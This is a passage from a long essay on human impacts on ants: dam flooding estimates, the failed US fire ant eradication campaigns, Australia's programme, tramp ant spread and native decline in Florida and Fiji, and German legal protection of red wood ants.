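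The same method gives a rough figure for ants of all kinds. Colares and colleagues put the flooded forest at 2,512 square kilometres, not 3,129, so the area itself is uncertain by about a fifth. For the density, Schultheiss and colleagues' figures for tropical forest litter are 28 to 58 ants per square metre, nearly all of them foragers, which they took to be 22 percent of a colony. The low and high estimates are then

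28 × 2.512 billion m² × 100/22 ≈ 320 billion ants,

58 × 3.129 billion m² × 100/22 ≈ 825 billion ants.

The worldwide survey that also sampled the soil found about 1,000 ants per square metre. That density would raise the figure to between 2.5 and 3.1 trillion, without any correction for foragers. Balbina therefore displaced or drowned about 0.3 to 3 trillion ants, plus those in the trees. The first two estimates, which use the same method as the world total of 20 quadrillion, are between one in 60,000 and one in 25,000 of the world's ants.

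Nobody knows how many of the ants drowned. Some ants cope well with ordinary floods. Fire ants on South American floodplains cling together in a raft that carries the queen and larvae, and drift until they reach something solid. Many Amazonian ants nest in trees, above the seasonal high water. But a reservoir doesn't drain after a few months. Balbina's builders left the forest standing, and the trees died in the lake, so a colony in the canopy could at most have survived a while longer. Even a colony that reached the shore would usually have found other ants already living there.

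For dams as a whole, the area matters more than the fate of individual nests. The world's reservoirs cover roughly 300,000 to 500,000 square kilometres, depending mainly on how many small ones are counted and on whether the total includes natural lakes that a dam has merely raised. The land not under ice is about 130 million square kilometres. Reservoirs therefore cover

300,000 / 130,000,000 ≈ 0.2 percent to 500,000 / 130,000,000 ≈ 0.4 percent

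of it. If the flooded land had an average density of ants, which on the 20 quadrillion estimate is about 150 per square metre, then dams have taken the homes of about 45 to 75 trillion.

The true share could be lower, because part of every reservoir was already river or lake, and some of the largest reservoirs are in Canada and Siberia, where there are few ants. It could also be higher, because valley bottoms in the tropics have a great many ants and the damage extends beyond the water. Emer and colleagues found altered ant communities several hundred metres from the shore. But even if the flooded land had three times the average density of ants, and the damage around the edges doubled the area affected, the share would be only 1 to 2.5 percent.

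More dams would slowly increase the area covered by reservoirs. Emer and colleagues cite a forecast that hydroelectric dams in the Brazilian Amazon will eventually destroy more than 10 million hectares (100,000 square kilometres). That is a fifth to a third of the area of all existing reservoirs, but less than 0.1 percent of the world's ice-free land. Farmland already covers about a hundred times as much land as reservoirs.

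## The failed campaigns to eradicate fire ants in the United States

Unlike anyone in the dam story, many people in the American South wanted ants dead. From 1957 to 1978, the federal government and the southern states spread insecticide over tens of millions of acres to get rid of imported fire ants. The ants now live on more than ten times as much land as they did then. Even complete success would have eliminated them only in the United States, because they come from South America and nobody proposed to poison them there.

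### The spread from Mobile

The black imported fire ant, *Solenopsis richteri*, arrived at the port of Mobile, Alabama, around 1918, and the red imported fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*, arrived there in the 1930s. The red species did most of the later spreading. Entomologists treated the two as one species until the early 1970s, so it is often unclear which one an early report describes.

Both species of imported fire ant build hard earth mounds in open, sunny ground and swarm out to sting whatever disturbs them. According to *The Imported Fire Ant*, a 1963 booklet from the US Department of Agriculture, an average nest held about 100,000 ants, and badly infested farmland had 20 to 40 mounds per acre. The mounds damaged harvesting machinery, and farmers had trouble hiring people to work among them. When the ants multiplied around Atlanta in 1962, Georgia's agriculture department took 3,000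 telephone calls in 15 days.

Allen (1958), in *History of the Imported Fire Ant in the Southeast*, called the ants a nuisance rather than an economic pest and blamed the eradication programme on large landowners who wanted a federal subsidy. Allen worked for Alabama's conservation department, which had fallen out with the agriculture officials over dead wildlife.

The table combines Allen's figures for the infested area with later figures from *Development of Integrated Pest Management Programs for the Red Imported Fire Ant* (Drees and Gold, 2003) and a recent University of Tennessee fire ant guide.

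| Date | Infested area (million acres) | Square kilometres | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 1932 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 800 to 1,200 | Allen |
| 1950 | 2 to 3 | 8,000 to 12,000 | Allen |
| 1958 | 20 to 30 | 80,000 to 120,000 | Allen |
| About 2002 | 316 | 1.28 million | Drees and Gold |
| Recent | more than 367 | 1.49 million | University of Tennessee |

The last two figures cover most of the land in the southeastern states, including places with few mounds, so the exact ratios mean little. But the ants were clearly spreading fast before the federal programme had treated much land. On their own, they advanced one to three miles a year in the 1930s and 1940s. Allen attributed much of the sudden expansion in the 1950s to colonies that had been carried earlier by car or train, or in shipments of soil and nursery plants. In *The Fire Ant Wars*, the historian Joshua Buhs found that the ants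 also benefited from the way people disturbed the southern landscape after the Second World War.

### From heptachlor to mirex

Alabama made the first organised attempt in 1937, putting cyanide dust on mounds across 2,000 acres. Mississippi spent $15,000 on its own programme in 1948. Both states soon gave up. In 1957 Congress gave USDA $2.4 million to start a joint programme with the states, which used heptachlor and dieldrin, two insecticides that stay poisonous in soil for a long time. The standard dose of heptachlor was two pounds per acre, which USDA later cut to two quarter-pound applications, three to six months apart.

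The programme failed whether its goal was eradication or control, and it is not entirely clear which it was. The 1963 booklet describes "an eradication program", and the agriculture officials who lobbied for the programme had asked for eradication. But *On the Eradication of Imported Fire Ants* (Lofgren and Weidhaas, 1972) describes the objective as control and containment within the area the ants already occupied. Allen thought it had become a control programme by October 1958, when Alabama stopped expecting to treat whole woodlands.

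In 1962, USDA switched to a bait made of the insecticide mirex, soybean oil and ground corncobs. The bait put only 3.4 grams of mirex on each acre, and USDA believed it harmed neither people nor wildlife. The 1963 booklet reported that mirex had eradicated the ants in Jackson, Mississippi, and that treatment in Arkansas and the Carolinas was in the "cleanup" stage. Forty years later, Drees and Gold listed all four states as infested.

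Spreading bait over whole counties required aircraft. Nautilus' *Ants Go Marching* (2013) describes five Second World War bombers taking off from a Florida airfield in October 1967, each carrying 10,000 pounds of cargo, to drop bait on Sarasota and the land nearby.

Heptachlor had killed birds and fish, and mirex turned out to be a possible carcinogen that persisted in wildlife and human tissue. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began cancelling mirex's registration in the early 1970s. Drees and Gold date the final cancellation to 1977, while Williams dates it to 1978 in *The Development of Toxic Baits*. Most uses ended in December 1977 and the last ground applications in June 1978, which probably explains the difference.

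### How much land the programme treated

Williams, a USDA entomologist, wrote that the programme treated over 140 million acres with mirex between 1962 and 1978. That total counts land again each time it was re-treated. Drees and Gold put the area of land treated at about 46.6 million acres, or 189,000 square kilometres. This is almost exactly a third of 140 million, so someone may have assumed three treatments per acre instead of measuring the area on a map. Nautilus gives a similar figure of 77,220 square miles, about 49 million acres.

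Nautilus also reports that aircraft dropped 143 million pounds of mirex. That figure must be the weight of the bait, since it is nearly three pounds per acre treated, several hundred times the dose of mirex itself. Bait with 0.3 percent mirex, a common strength, would have contained about 430,000 pounds of the poison.

The programme baited 140 million acres over 16 years, more than either estimate of the area the ants occupied in 1958, but never all of it at once. It averaged under 9 million acres a year, less than half of even the lower 1958 estimate. Nautilus puts the cost at close to $200 million and reports that the ants nearly doubled their range during the campaign.

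The ant biologist E. O. Wilson called the mirex programme the "Vietnam of entomology", according to Nautilus. Wilson grew up in Mobile and at 12 found a fire ant mound in the vacant lot next door. In 1949 he helped survey the infestation for the state of Alabama.

### Why a good bait kills slowly

Killing one fire ant colony is fairly easy. USDA evaluated 150 chemicals for treating individual mounds, and more than 50 became products for the public. But nobody could find and treat every mound across several states. The alternative was to scatter bait and let the ants carry it to their queen.

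A forager carries poisoned oil from the bait back to the nest and passes it by mouth to other workers, who share it with the larvae and the queen. The poison must act slowly enough for the forager to pass it on before she dies. It must also work over a wide range of doses, because the oil is diluted at each exchange and some ants get far more than others.

USDA therefore looked for chemicals that, across at least a tenfold range of doses, killed fewer than 15 percent of workers in the first day but more than 85 percent within two weeks. In one set of tests that Williams reported, oil with 1 percent mirex killed none of the workers that fed on it within one day, 84 percent within three days, and all of them within six. Oil with 0.1 percent mirex took 14 days to kill them all.

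Very few chemicals kill fire ants after a delay across a wide range of doses. Between 1958 and 1981, the USDA tested 7,110 chemicals, plant extracts and special mixtures. Of the 5,730 chemicals in Williams's main tally, 86 percent didn't kill enough ants and 8 percent killed them too quickly. Mirex was the only one that killed after a delay over a hundredfold range of doses. When the EPA cancelled its registration, farmers had no registered chemical left to use against fire ants on farmland.

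### From 750 colonies to one

Mirex worked extremely well on small areas. *Imported Fire Ant Toxic Bait Studies* (Banks, Lofgren and colleagues, 1964) describes a trial in which an aircraft spread bait over 960 acres of varied ground. On 33 observation plots of half an acre to an acre and a half, the researchers counted 750 colonies before the treatment and one eight months after it.

A survival rate of one in 750 sounds close to eradication, but how close depends on the number of colonies at the start. If the plots averaged about an acre, there were some 23 colonies per acre. At that density, 10 million acres, a third to a half of the area infested in 1958, would hold 230 million colonies. The same kill rate would leave

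230,000,000 / 750 ≈ 307,000 colonies.

This estimate is rough because it rests on a single surviving colony. With a count of one, the 95 percent range for the true average is 0.025 to 5.6 survivors per sample, which corresponds to between about 8,000 and 1.7 million remaining colonies.

Lofgren, who had developed the bait and worked on the trial, assessed eradication with Weidhaas in 1972 in what they called "a theoretical appraisal". The trial's results alone support a theoretical case that repeated baiting could eradicate the ants. If each round of bait leaves one colony in 750, a second round would reduce the 307,000 survivors to about 400, and a third would probably eliminate them.

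Surviving colonies would breed between rounds of baiting, but this could delay eradication without preventing it. Suppose that aircraft bait the whole area once a year and that each surviving colony, with so much empty ground around it, successfully founds ten new ones a year. The 307,000 colonies would grow to 3.4 million before the second round, which would cut them to 4,500. They would recover to about 49,000 before the third round, which would leave 66. After a fourth round, about one colony would remain.

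The calculation assumes, however, that every colony has the same chance of getting the bait in every round. If a share *m* of the colonies live where the bait never reaches them, the number left after *k* rounds, ignoring breeding, is

230,000,000 × [*m* + (1 − *m*) / 750^*k*].

The second term soon shrinks to almost nothing, but the first stays the same. If *m* is 1 percent, 2.3 million colonies survive no matter how many times the aircraft return, and their young queens can fly out over the cleared land.

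Real programmes missed some land in every round. According to the University of Tennessee's guide, restrictions on bait use put some land off limits, and treating even a large part of one state isn't feasible. In Alabama, according to Allen, officials first planned to cover all infested land, regardless of who owned it or how they used it. They later settled for treating fields and pastures, with spot treatments in the woods.

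Mirex bait also missed newly mated queens, which don't forage while founding a nest, and it left no residue that could poison them later. USDA knew this in 1963 and hoped to solve the problem by timing treatments precisely. In the tests that Banks and colleagues described, land treated in the first half of the year had ants again by that autumn, while land treated in the second half stayed clear until autumn of the following year. In both cases, reinfestation appeared to follow the main mating flights in May and June. The 960-acre trial site covered only one and a half square miles, and fire ant queens often fly several miles.

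### Competitors and extra queens

Poison can also make cleared land easier for fire ants to take over, because many native ants, which compete with fire ants, eat the same bait and die. In the formula for colony numbers, *N* × (1 + *b* − *d*), a round of bait raises the death rate *d* for a season, but by removing competitors it may raise the founding rate *b* for longer. The University of Tennessee warns that if regular treatment stops, an area may within a year or two have more fire ants than it did before treatment. Drees and Gold advise against scattering bait where there are few fire ant mounds, or where people want to keep the native ants.

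Some scientists suspect that mirex helped the fire ant expand its range in this way. It may well have in places, but the doubling of the range during the campaign isn't good evidence for it. The infested area had already grown about tenfold in the eight years before 1958, when USDA had barely started its eradication efforts, and nobody knows how far the ants would have spread without mirex.

In the early 1970s researchers reported a second kind of fire ant colony in the United States, with many queens instead of one. Killing one queen doesn't end such a colony, and its queens can found new nests on foot. Its workers also don't defend a territory against their neighbours, which is what keeps the mounds of single-queen colonies apart. According to Drees and Gold, single-queen colonies normally have 50 to 75 mounds per hectare, while many-queened ones can have up to 500 mounds and 50 million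 ants per hectare. That is 5,000 ants per square metre, over 30 times the world average implied by the estimate of 20 quadrillion ants.

### What people settled for

By the mid-1980s officials had given up on eradicating fire ants from the Southeast. Amdro, a slow-acting bait, had come on the market in 1980, but its users no longer aimed to clear whole states. Drees and Gold describe the new goal as preventing the problems that fire ants cause. A typical approach is to scatter bait over a lawn or park, treat any mounds that are still a nuisance, and repeat the process. In Texas alone, fire ant damage and control cost an estimated $1.2 billion a year.

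The failed campaigns are evidence that a much more powerful species can't always get rid of a weaker one, even if it wants to. But they failed only partly because the ants were resilient. The best poison also endangered the people using it, and repeatedly treating all the infested land would have cost far more than Congress was willing to spend. A safer poison, or a government that cared less about side effects, would have removed one of those obstacles.

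### Australia's attempt

Australia is still trying to eradicate the red imported fire ant, which inspectors found in Brisbane in 2001, and aims to be free of it by 2032. GHD's *NFAEP End of Tranche 1 Assurance Gate 0 Strategic Review* (2026), written for the Queensland government, puts spending up to 2017 at A$367 million. Governments then committed A$411.4 million to a ten-year plan, and in 2023 adopted a new plan worth A$592.8 million for the four years to June 2027. The two plans overlap, so adding the three amounts could count some money twice.

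The programme has probably slowed the ants. According to the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program reviews*, an independent review in 2021 put the spread at about 4.9 kilometres a year, compared with 48 in the United States. The American figure presumably includes ants that people carried, since it is about ten times the fastest natural spread that Allen recorded. The review concluded that eradication was still technically possible, but only with a major change in strategy and much more money.

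Even so, the infested area has grown. The Invasive Species Council, a campaign group, says it grew from about 600,000 to 850,000 hectares while governments were spending too little. In August 2026, Local Ipswich News reported in *Fire ant war moves deeper into Ipswich as part of new strategy* that eradication treatment was moving into the core of the infestation for the first time, after years in which the programme had concentrated on containment.

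GHD found that treatment was behind schedule. In 2024-25 crews spent the whole treatment budget but treated only 577,289 hectares, 71 percent of the target, so each hectare cost about A$155 instead of the planned A$109. The programme now plans four rounds of treatment. If A$155 is the price of one round, four rounds over 850,000 hectares would cost about A$530 million, nearly as much as the whole four-year budget, which also has to pay for searching, enforcement and administration. GHD rated its confidence in the programme "Amber" and called eradication achievable, but the review's terms excluded assessing whether eradication was technically feasible.

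Queensland also has a separate programme to suppress the ants. In July, the state's primary industries minister, Tony Perrett, announced that aerial treatment had cut fire ants by an average of 86 percent in some of the most heavily infested areas (Queensland Government, *Queensland further extinguishing fire ant numbers*, 2026). The announcement doesn't explain how this was measured. If the figure is right, it is a relief for people living there, but one ant in seven is left, and the population needs to double only about three times to recover. Mirex made a larger cut in the 1964 trial, reducing the number of colonies by 99.9 percent.

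The case for continuing rests partly on what failure would cost. *Red Imported Fire Ants and Australian households* (Watson and Campbell, 2026), written for the Australia Institute, a think tank, estimates that fire ants across the whole country would cost households A$1.08 billion a year, about seven times the current plan's average annual budget. Householders would spend over half of that on killing ants, at an assumed A$83 per detached house. The estimate leaves out agriculture and the environment, but it assumes that 30 percent of Australians would be stung every year.

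Funding beyond June 2027 is uncertain. In Beef Central's *Fire ant detection in Sydney raises concerns about Australian biosecurity* (October 2026), the opposition MP Darren Chester said the next phase had not been secured. GHD had already warned that the uncertainty was making it harder to hire staff and buy supplies.

Chester was responding to the discovery of a nest at a Sydney freight site, hundreds of kilometres from the main infestation. In November, officials destroyed another nest at an industrial site in Auburn, in western Sydney, and then found that the infestation was wider. It included the first many-queened colony detected in New South Wales, according to The Queenslander's *Wider fire ant infestation found as taskforce announced* (2026). The nest may have been there for up to a year. Experts believe it came from a different source than the earlier one, and the state's agriculture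 minister said the ants had probably arrived with goods from overseas. Australia could therefore clear Queensland of fire ants and still have to deal with new arrivals.

### Eradications that worked

People have eradicated ants from much smaller areas. Chester noted that fire ants had been eradicated before at Port Botany, Sydney's container port. Watson and Campbell cite Western Australia's October 2023 announcement that it was free of an invasive ant. On the Queensland island of Minjerribah, where fire ants were found in July 2023, the Department of Agriculture's *National Fire Ant Eradication Program National Management Group communique* (2024) reported a significant reduction in nests by December 2024, but not yet eradication.

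A larger success involves yellow crazy ants, another invasive species, in Far North Queensland. 4CA's *Yellow Crazy Ant eradication milestone highlights need for continued federal funding* (2026) reported in April that the authorities had declared a further 180 hectares free of them, bringing the total to more than 1,255 hectares. That is about 0.15 percent of the area fire ants infest in the state, and yellow crazy ants still live in other parts of the region.

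On a site of a few hectares, a crew can search all the ground, treat every nest it finds and keep coming back for years. If the ants have only just arrived, there are also no older colonies nearby for new queens to come from. Yellow crazy ants are easier to contain than fire ants because their new colonies mostly spread on foot, so a crew that has cleared a patch can concentrate on guarding its edges. Fire ant queens can fly in and land anywhere in the patch.

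## Ants spread by trade, and the native ants that decline

The fire ants in Sydney had probably arrived with goods from overseas, and hundreds of other ant species have travelled the same way. Entomologists use the term "tramp ant" for a species that spreads around the world through trade and thrives in places people have disturbed. Tramp ants have benefited greatly from human activity, while many ants that live in only one region have declined.

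A team led by the ecologist Mark Wong made the fullest count of ants spread by people, using more than 146,000 records of where ants had been found. According to the University of Western Australia's *Tiny ants big news when it comes to hitchhiking across the planet* (2023), people had carried at least 520 species beyond their native regions, and about 60 percent of those had established wild populations in at least one new region. National Geographic reported that this was twice as many alien ants as researchers had previously known of. People have therefore moved roughly 4 percent of known ant species, and roughly 2 percent have settled somewhere new.

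Almost all of them travel by accident, in soil, potted plants and cargo. *Forecasting alien species establishment and source regions*, a study of ants that might invade Japan, explains why inspectors miss them: two thirds of the species that often slip past border control live in soil or leaf litter, and they can enter as single queens or very small colonies inside large volumes of cargo. In species whose queens start nests alone, one mated queen in a flowerpot could be enough to found a population.

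Ants that arrive this way usually come ashore at a port and end up in a garden, a roadside or a building site. Construction has often removed the native ants that would have competed with them, and it does less harm to colonies with many queens. *Ritualized aggressive behavior reveals distinct social structures* reports that in the tawny crazy ant's native South America, neighbouring nests tolerated one another more often along roadsides in Uruguay than at sites in Argentina, and the roadside nests had more queens. People had heavily disturbed most of the roadside sites, and many also flooded. One possible reason for the difference is that when a flood or a digger breaks up a colony with many queens, the fragments can still breed, and they don't waste workers fighting each other while they recover. Another is that people carry pieces of colonies along the roads.

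### One supercolony along 6,000 kilometres of coast

The best-studied tramp ant is the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*. In its native range, its colonies are at most several hundred metres across, and workers from different colonies fight. Abroad, it forms supercolonies, networks of many nests whose workers do not fight. Moffett (2019) describes single colonies that have spread over hundreds of square kilometres and reached other continents in cargo.

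Biologists can't follow ants from nest to nest along a coastline, so they put ants from different nests together and watch whether they fight. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, collected about 5,000 workers from one nest at each of 33 sites in southern Europe. They put one worker from each of two sites into a small vial for ten minutes and scored the encounter from 0 (the ants ignored each other) to 5 (a prolonged fight). In 98 percent of 1,151 trials, the ants either fought vigorously or showed no hostility at all.

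The sites fell into two supercolonies. The smaller one consisted of three sites in eastern Spain, and the main one ran from Italy to the Atlantic coast of Spain. Workers from the same supercolony never fought, even when their nests were thousands of kilometres apart. At least one ant died in 235 of the 241 trials between workers from different supercolonies.

Giraud and colleagues found good evidence that ants from the two supercolonies tell friend from stranger by inherited differences, rather than by smells they pick up from their food or nest. They kept colonies under the same laboratory conditions and tested them again after 18 months. No worker lives that long, so every ant in the later tests had grown up in the laboratory. Ants from the two supercolonies still killed each other every time.

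The 6,000 kilometres is the length of coastline along which the team sampled, at sites almost 190 kilometres apart on average. The survey shows that ants from widely separated places accept one another, but it doesn't show an unbroken chain of nests. The ants aren't close relatives either. Nests in the main supercolony differed considerably in their DNA, and pairs of nests that differed more were no more hostile to each other.

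The ants share a set of recognition chemicals in the waxy coating on their bodies. Brandt, van Wilgenburg and colleagues (2009), in *The scent of supercolonies*, made seven of these chemicals in the laboratory. They mixed each one into wax taken from an ant's own colony, coated a live worker with the mixture and put her among ten of her nestmates. The nestmates attacked these workers more often than workers coated only with their own colony's wax. A mixture of five chemicals provoked still more attacks. A similar chemical that Argentine ants don't carry had no such effect, so the attacks were not just a response to an unfamiliar coating. The reaction to each chemical also varied between colonies, as expected if each colony has its own recognition label.

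Researchers have used the same methods to link supercolonies on different continents. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* also summarises the evidence on the Argentine ant, whose supercolonies around the world go back to at least seven founding events outside the native area. The dominant ones in Europe, Japan and California probably go back to the same event. Workers from these three places don't fight each other and have similar surface chemicals. Inspectors can use such tests to trace new arrivals. When Argentine ants appeared in the Japanese city of Nara, researchers tested them against four known supercolonies. *Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports that the new ants fought fiercely with ants from three of these, which left the fourth as the likely source.

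### Where the Argentine ant retreated

Even the Argentine ant sometimes loses territory. Since 1993, students and volunteers have surveyed Stanford University's Jasper Ridge preserve in California, visiting an average of 288 sites twice a year and recording every ant species they find within 20 metres. For roughly the first seven years, Argentine ants seemed to be spreading across the preserve and displacing native ants. But Kubota reported in *Stanford survey suggests climate change has reduced the presence of invasive Argentine ants* that the area they occupied shrank between 1994 and 2020, by 30 percent in the autumn surveys and 27 percent in the spring.

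Over the same period, the native winter ant's range in the spring surveys grew by 70 percent. The ranges of two other native species shrank in at least one season, and those of two more stayed about the same.

The retreat followed an extreme drought from 2012 to 2015. Argentine ants seek out water around houses, so a drought harms them more when people also stop watering their gardens. The researchers' statistical model linked the decline directly to changes in rainfall and summer temperatures. Winter ants can also kill Argentine ants with a chemical secretion, but the biologist Deborah Gordon, who started the survey, thinks this is unlikely to be a major reason for the winter ants' success.

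Like the Danish records, the survey measures range rather than population size. It covers just one preserve, where Argentine ants still occupied about 70 percent of their earlier area. It does show that seven years of data can be badly misleading, because anyone who had stopped the survey in 2000 would have predicted that the native ants would keep losing range.

### Fifty-four years of leaf litter in Florida

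Andrew Suarez, Douglas Booher and Corrie Moreau combined museum collections with surveys of leaf-litter ants in Florida from 1965 to 2019. The University of Illinois reported that 30 percent of the 177 species in the later surveys, or about 53, were introduced. Researchers collected introduced species about twice as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, and native ants declined even in protected natural areas.

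The change was greatest in southern Florida, where the introduced ants' share rose from 43 to 73 percent. If these are shares of the ants collected, introduced ants would have had to increase 3.6-fold to produce that rise without any loss of native ants. If they only doubled, as they did across the state, the number of native ants must have fallen by about 44 percent.

The team also set up more than 300 live colonies in artificial nests and introduced workers from other colonies of the same species. Most of the introduced species accepted the outsiders, while most of the native ones rejected them. Booher thinks this gives the introduced ants an advantage, because nests that cooperate act like one colony over a large area. The experiment fits what biologists know of Argentine ants but doesn't prove that cooperation caused the takeover. Introduced species also have to survive a sea voyage and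 life in a city, and those that do may differ from native ants in many other ways.

Native leaf-litter ants still greatly outnumber introduced ones in Florida as a whole. Many of the natives are specialist hunters a few millimetres long that need damp litter under trees, so clearing those trees harms them even if no introduced ants arrive.

### Three thousand years in Fiji

Florida's record begins in 1965, long after people had transformed the state. For Fiji, Cong Liu and colleagues used DNA from museum specimens to estimate how ant populations had grown or shrunk over thousands of years, in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna* (*Science*, September 2025). According to Mongabay, they sequenced more than 4,100 specimens from 144 species, 88 of them endemic to Fiji. DNA breaks down in old specimens, so the team had to work with small fragments.

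The method works because a population's history affects how many rare genetic variants it contains. A new mutation begins in a single individual, so every new variant starts out rare. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Methods, Data Types, and Temporal Sampling Schemes* (Reid and Pinsky, 2022) explains that a growing population has more rare variants than a population of constant size, while a shrinking one has fewer. When a population shrinks, chance tends to remove the rare variants first, since only a few individuals carry them.

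Shared ancestry also contains information about population size. Take two copies of the same gene from a population with *N*ₑ breeding individuals, each of which has two copies. The chance that both descend from the same copy one generation earlier is

1 / (2*N*ₑ),

so on average their common ancestor lived 2*N*ₑ generations ago. That is 2,000 generations for a population of 1,000, and 20,000 for one of 10,000. Copies that separated longer ago have accumulated more differences. Because different parts of the genome trace back to ancestors at different times, a computer model can estimate the population's size at several points in the past. (Male ants have only one copy of each gene, which changes the formula slightly but not the principle.)

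Liu and colleagues found that 79 percent of the endemic species were in decline, or about 70 species if the percentage applies to all 88. The declines began after people reached Fiji about 3,000 years ago and accelerated in the past 300 years, a period that includes European contact, modern farming and global trade.

Other ants did well. The team identified at least 65 occasions on which ants had colonised Fiji, from natural arrivals millions of years ago to recent ones in cargo. In *Revealed*, a summary for the journal's publisher, Beckwith reported that the species introduced by people had generally expanded, especially in disturbed lowlands. So had the native ants that also live on other Pacific islands.

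Among the endemic species, sensitivity to habitat disturbance was the best predictor of decline. Most endemic species live in undisturbed forest at high elevations. Smithsonian magazine's *Fiji’s Ants Are Struggling* reported that a few seemed stable, probably because they could adapt to farms and towns.

In Fiji, forest ants declined because people wanted farmland and goods from abroad, regardless of what anyone thought about ants. This destruction is incidental, as in the dam story, but it affects most of the ant species that live only in Fiji rather than a single nest.

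### What the genomes cannot show

The 79 percent is the proportion of Fiji's ant species that are declining. It doesn't measure how many ants have been lost or how many are left. A species could have lost half its colonies and still be common, or have lost a tenth and be close to extinction because it was always rare.

Genetic models estimate the effective population size, which is the number of breeders in an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate as the real one. Reid and Pinsky note that it is usually smaller than the number of animals, sometimes by a factor of a thousand or more. The gap is especially large in ants because workers rarely breed. A species with 10,000 single-queen colonies of 1,000 workers each has ten million workers but only 10,000 breeding queens. Genetic estimates are therefore closer to a count of colonies than of ants.

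In *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees*, Edwards, Esquerré and colleagues (2026) analysed the DNA of another Fijian insect, the canopy bee *Hylaeus navai*, and inferred that its effective population had fallen by about 99 percent since European colonisation. One of their methods put the current effective population at about 2,600 and another at 121. They chose not to interpret these present-day estimates, but were much more confident that the bee had declined.

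The dates are uncertain too, since the models measure time in generations or mutations, and researchers have to convert it into years. Suppose an ant's decline began 1,000 generations ago. If a generation takes three years, that was 3,000 years ago, when people arrived in Fiji. If it takes five, the decline began 2,000 years before they arrived. Errors in the conversion could weaken the link with human settlement, but they couldn't make a growing population look like a shrinking one.

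Divided populations are a more serious problem. *The Confounding Effect of Population Structure on Bayesian Skyline Plot Inferences* reports that a widely used type of genetic model can show a decline in a population of partly separate groups even when the total number has stayed the same. Ants confined to forests on separate mountains are likely to live in such groups, while ants that thrive in farmland and towns probably mix more. Some of the contrast between the endemic and the widespread species could therefore come from where they live rather than from changes in their numbers.

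Very recent losses are also hard to detect in genomes. The regent honeyeater, an Australian songbird, has dropped from hundreds of thousands to fewer than 300. According to the Australian National University's *Century-old clues reveal hidden threat to Australian songbird*, it has lost 99 percent of its population but only 9 percent of its genetic diversity. In Reid and Pinsky's simulations, even the best methods needed large samples to reliably detect severe declines within the past 120 generations. For ants with three-year generations, that is 360 years, which covers the whole period of acceleration in Fiji. These ants could therefore have declined more in the past few decades than their genomes show.

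Despite these problems, the general pattern is plausible, because forest clearance and introduced competitors are likely to harm the same species that the models show declining. It may not hold on other islands. In the Azores, the 20-year survey of native forests found no significant decline in endemic arthropods. *Stability in the face of global decline* reports that even species found on a single island, which researchers had expected to decline most, generally remained stable. But the survey began in 1999, centuries after settlers had cleared most of the islands' forest, and it sampled only the remaining forest. The Azores could have lost many of their endemic insects long before then.

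### How many ant species are threatened or extinct

The Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) is the main register of extinction risk. For many years it covered only about 150 ant species, roughly one percent of those known, and nearly all the assessments dated from 1996. It listed most of the 150 as threatened and none as extinct. The high share of threatened species is weak evidence about ants in general, because assessors had concentrated on species they already knew to be rare.

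Other insects have also received little attention. According to Edwards and colleagues, insects make up 60 percent of animals but only 15 percent of the animals on the Red List, and only 2.6 percent of bee species have been assessed using sufficient data.

The Red List's rules can also miss slow declines like those in Fiji. Under its main test for falling numbers, a species normally counts as threatened if it has lost at least 30 percent of its population within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer. A species that lost 90 percent of its colonies at a steady rate over 300 years would lose about 7 percent in a decade, or 21 percent in thirty years. It could qualify under other tests, such as having a very small range, but somebody would first have to map its range. Entomologists have recognised 187 ant species in Fiji, and *Revision and Microtomography of the Pheidole knowlesi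 Group* reported that about 40 of them still had no formal description.

The absence of recorded extinctions is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred. Extinction is also hard to confirm, because an ant species that nobody has seen for decades may be living somewhere else. Collectors first found the Australian dinosaur ant, *Nothomyrmecia macrops*, in 1931, but expeditions failed to find it again until 1977, when a team came across it about a thousand kilometres from the original site.

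It is easier to make the opposite mistake and overlook extinctions. Any Fijian ant species that died out before somebody collected it has left no record, like ants that lived only in a flooded valley, so it is not counted in the 88 endemic species or the 79 percent.

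## Legal protection and relocation of red wood ant mounds in Central Europe

In Germany, Switzerland and Austria, the dam builder in the analogy might need a permit before disturbing the anthill, depending on the species. All three countries protect red wood ants, which build mounds of conifer needles and twigs up to two metres high, but their laws do very little for most other ants.

A large *Formica polyctena* mound can hold more than a million workers and several thousand queens, according to *Die Roten Waldameisen*, a guide from Switzerland's federal forest research institute (Wermelinger, Düggelin and colleagues, 2019). Red wood ants are slow to replace a lost nest. *F. polyctena* workers usually build a new nest close to the old one and carry queens and brood to it. Where colonies have a single queen, a young queen has to break into the nest of a different ant species, kill its queen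 and take over the workers to start a new colony, and most young queens die in the attempt. Red wood ants may therefore take a long time to return to a wood surrounded by fields after its last mound is lost.

### What the law covers

An annex to Germany's species protection ordinance, the *Verordnung zum Schutz wild lebender Tier- und Pflanzenarten* (2005), lists protected ants under 13 names, all in the genus *Formica*. Six are red wood ants, and a seventh, *F. nigricans*, is an old name that most specialists now assign to one of those six species. The rest are relatives that mostly build smaller mounds. About one in nine of Germany's 111 ant species is on the list, whereas the same annex covers every native bee.

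All the listed ants are "specially" protected, the lower of two grades. According to LUBW, the environment agency of Baden-Württemberg, this makes it illegal to kill them, take them from the wild or damage the places where they breed and rest. It is also illegal to seriously disturb "strictly" protected species while they are breeding or hibernating. The ordinance separately bans the use of gas, smoke and poisoned bait against specially protected animals, so a householder can put down poison for black garden ants in the kitchen but not for wood ants on the terrace.

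The main bans come from section 44 of Germany's Federal Nature Conservation Act, which makes a large exception for building. Once the authorities have approved a project and settled how the developer will offset the damage, the bans apply only to species that EU law protects, such as bats, sand lizards and wild birds. Red wood ants have only national protection, so the bans no longer apply to them. EGE, an owl conservation society, counts 2,585 specially or strictly protected species in Germany and says the bans protect only 598 of them from farming, forestry and approved construction.

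Even then, the Act's general rules on construction require developers to avoid whatever damage they reasonably can and to compensate for the rest. Berger (2024) explained in *Die fabelhafte Welt der Waldameisen*, a talk at a Deutsche Bahn conference, that only these rules apply to wood ants in rail projects with an approved landscape plan. An approval can still make relocation compulsory. In September 2025, BAIUDBw (2025), the office that manages infrastructure for the German armed forces, approved the extension of an ammunition depot at Wermutshausen and ordered the relocation of any wood ant colonies in the way.

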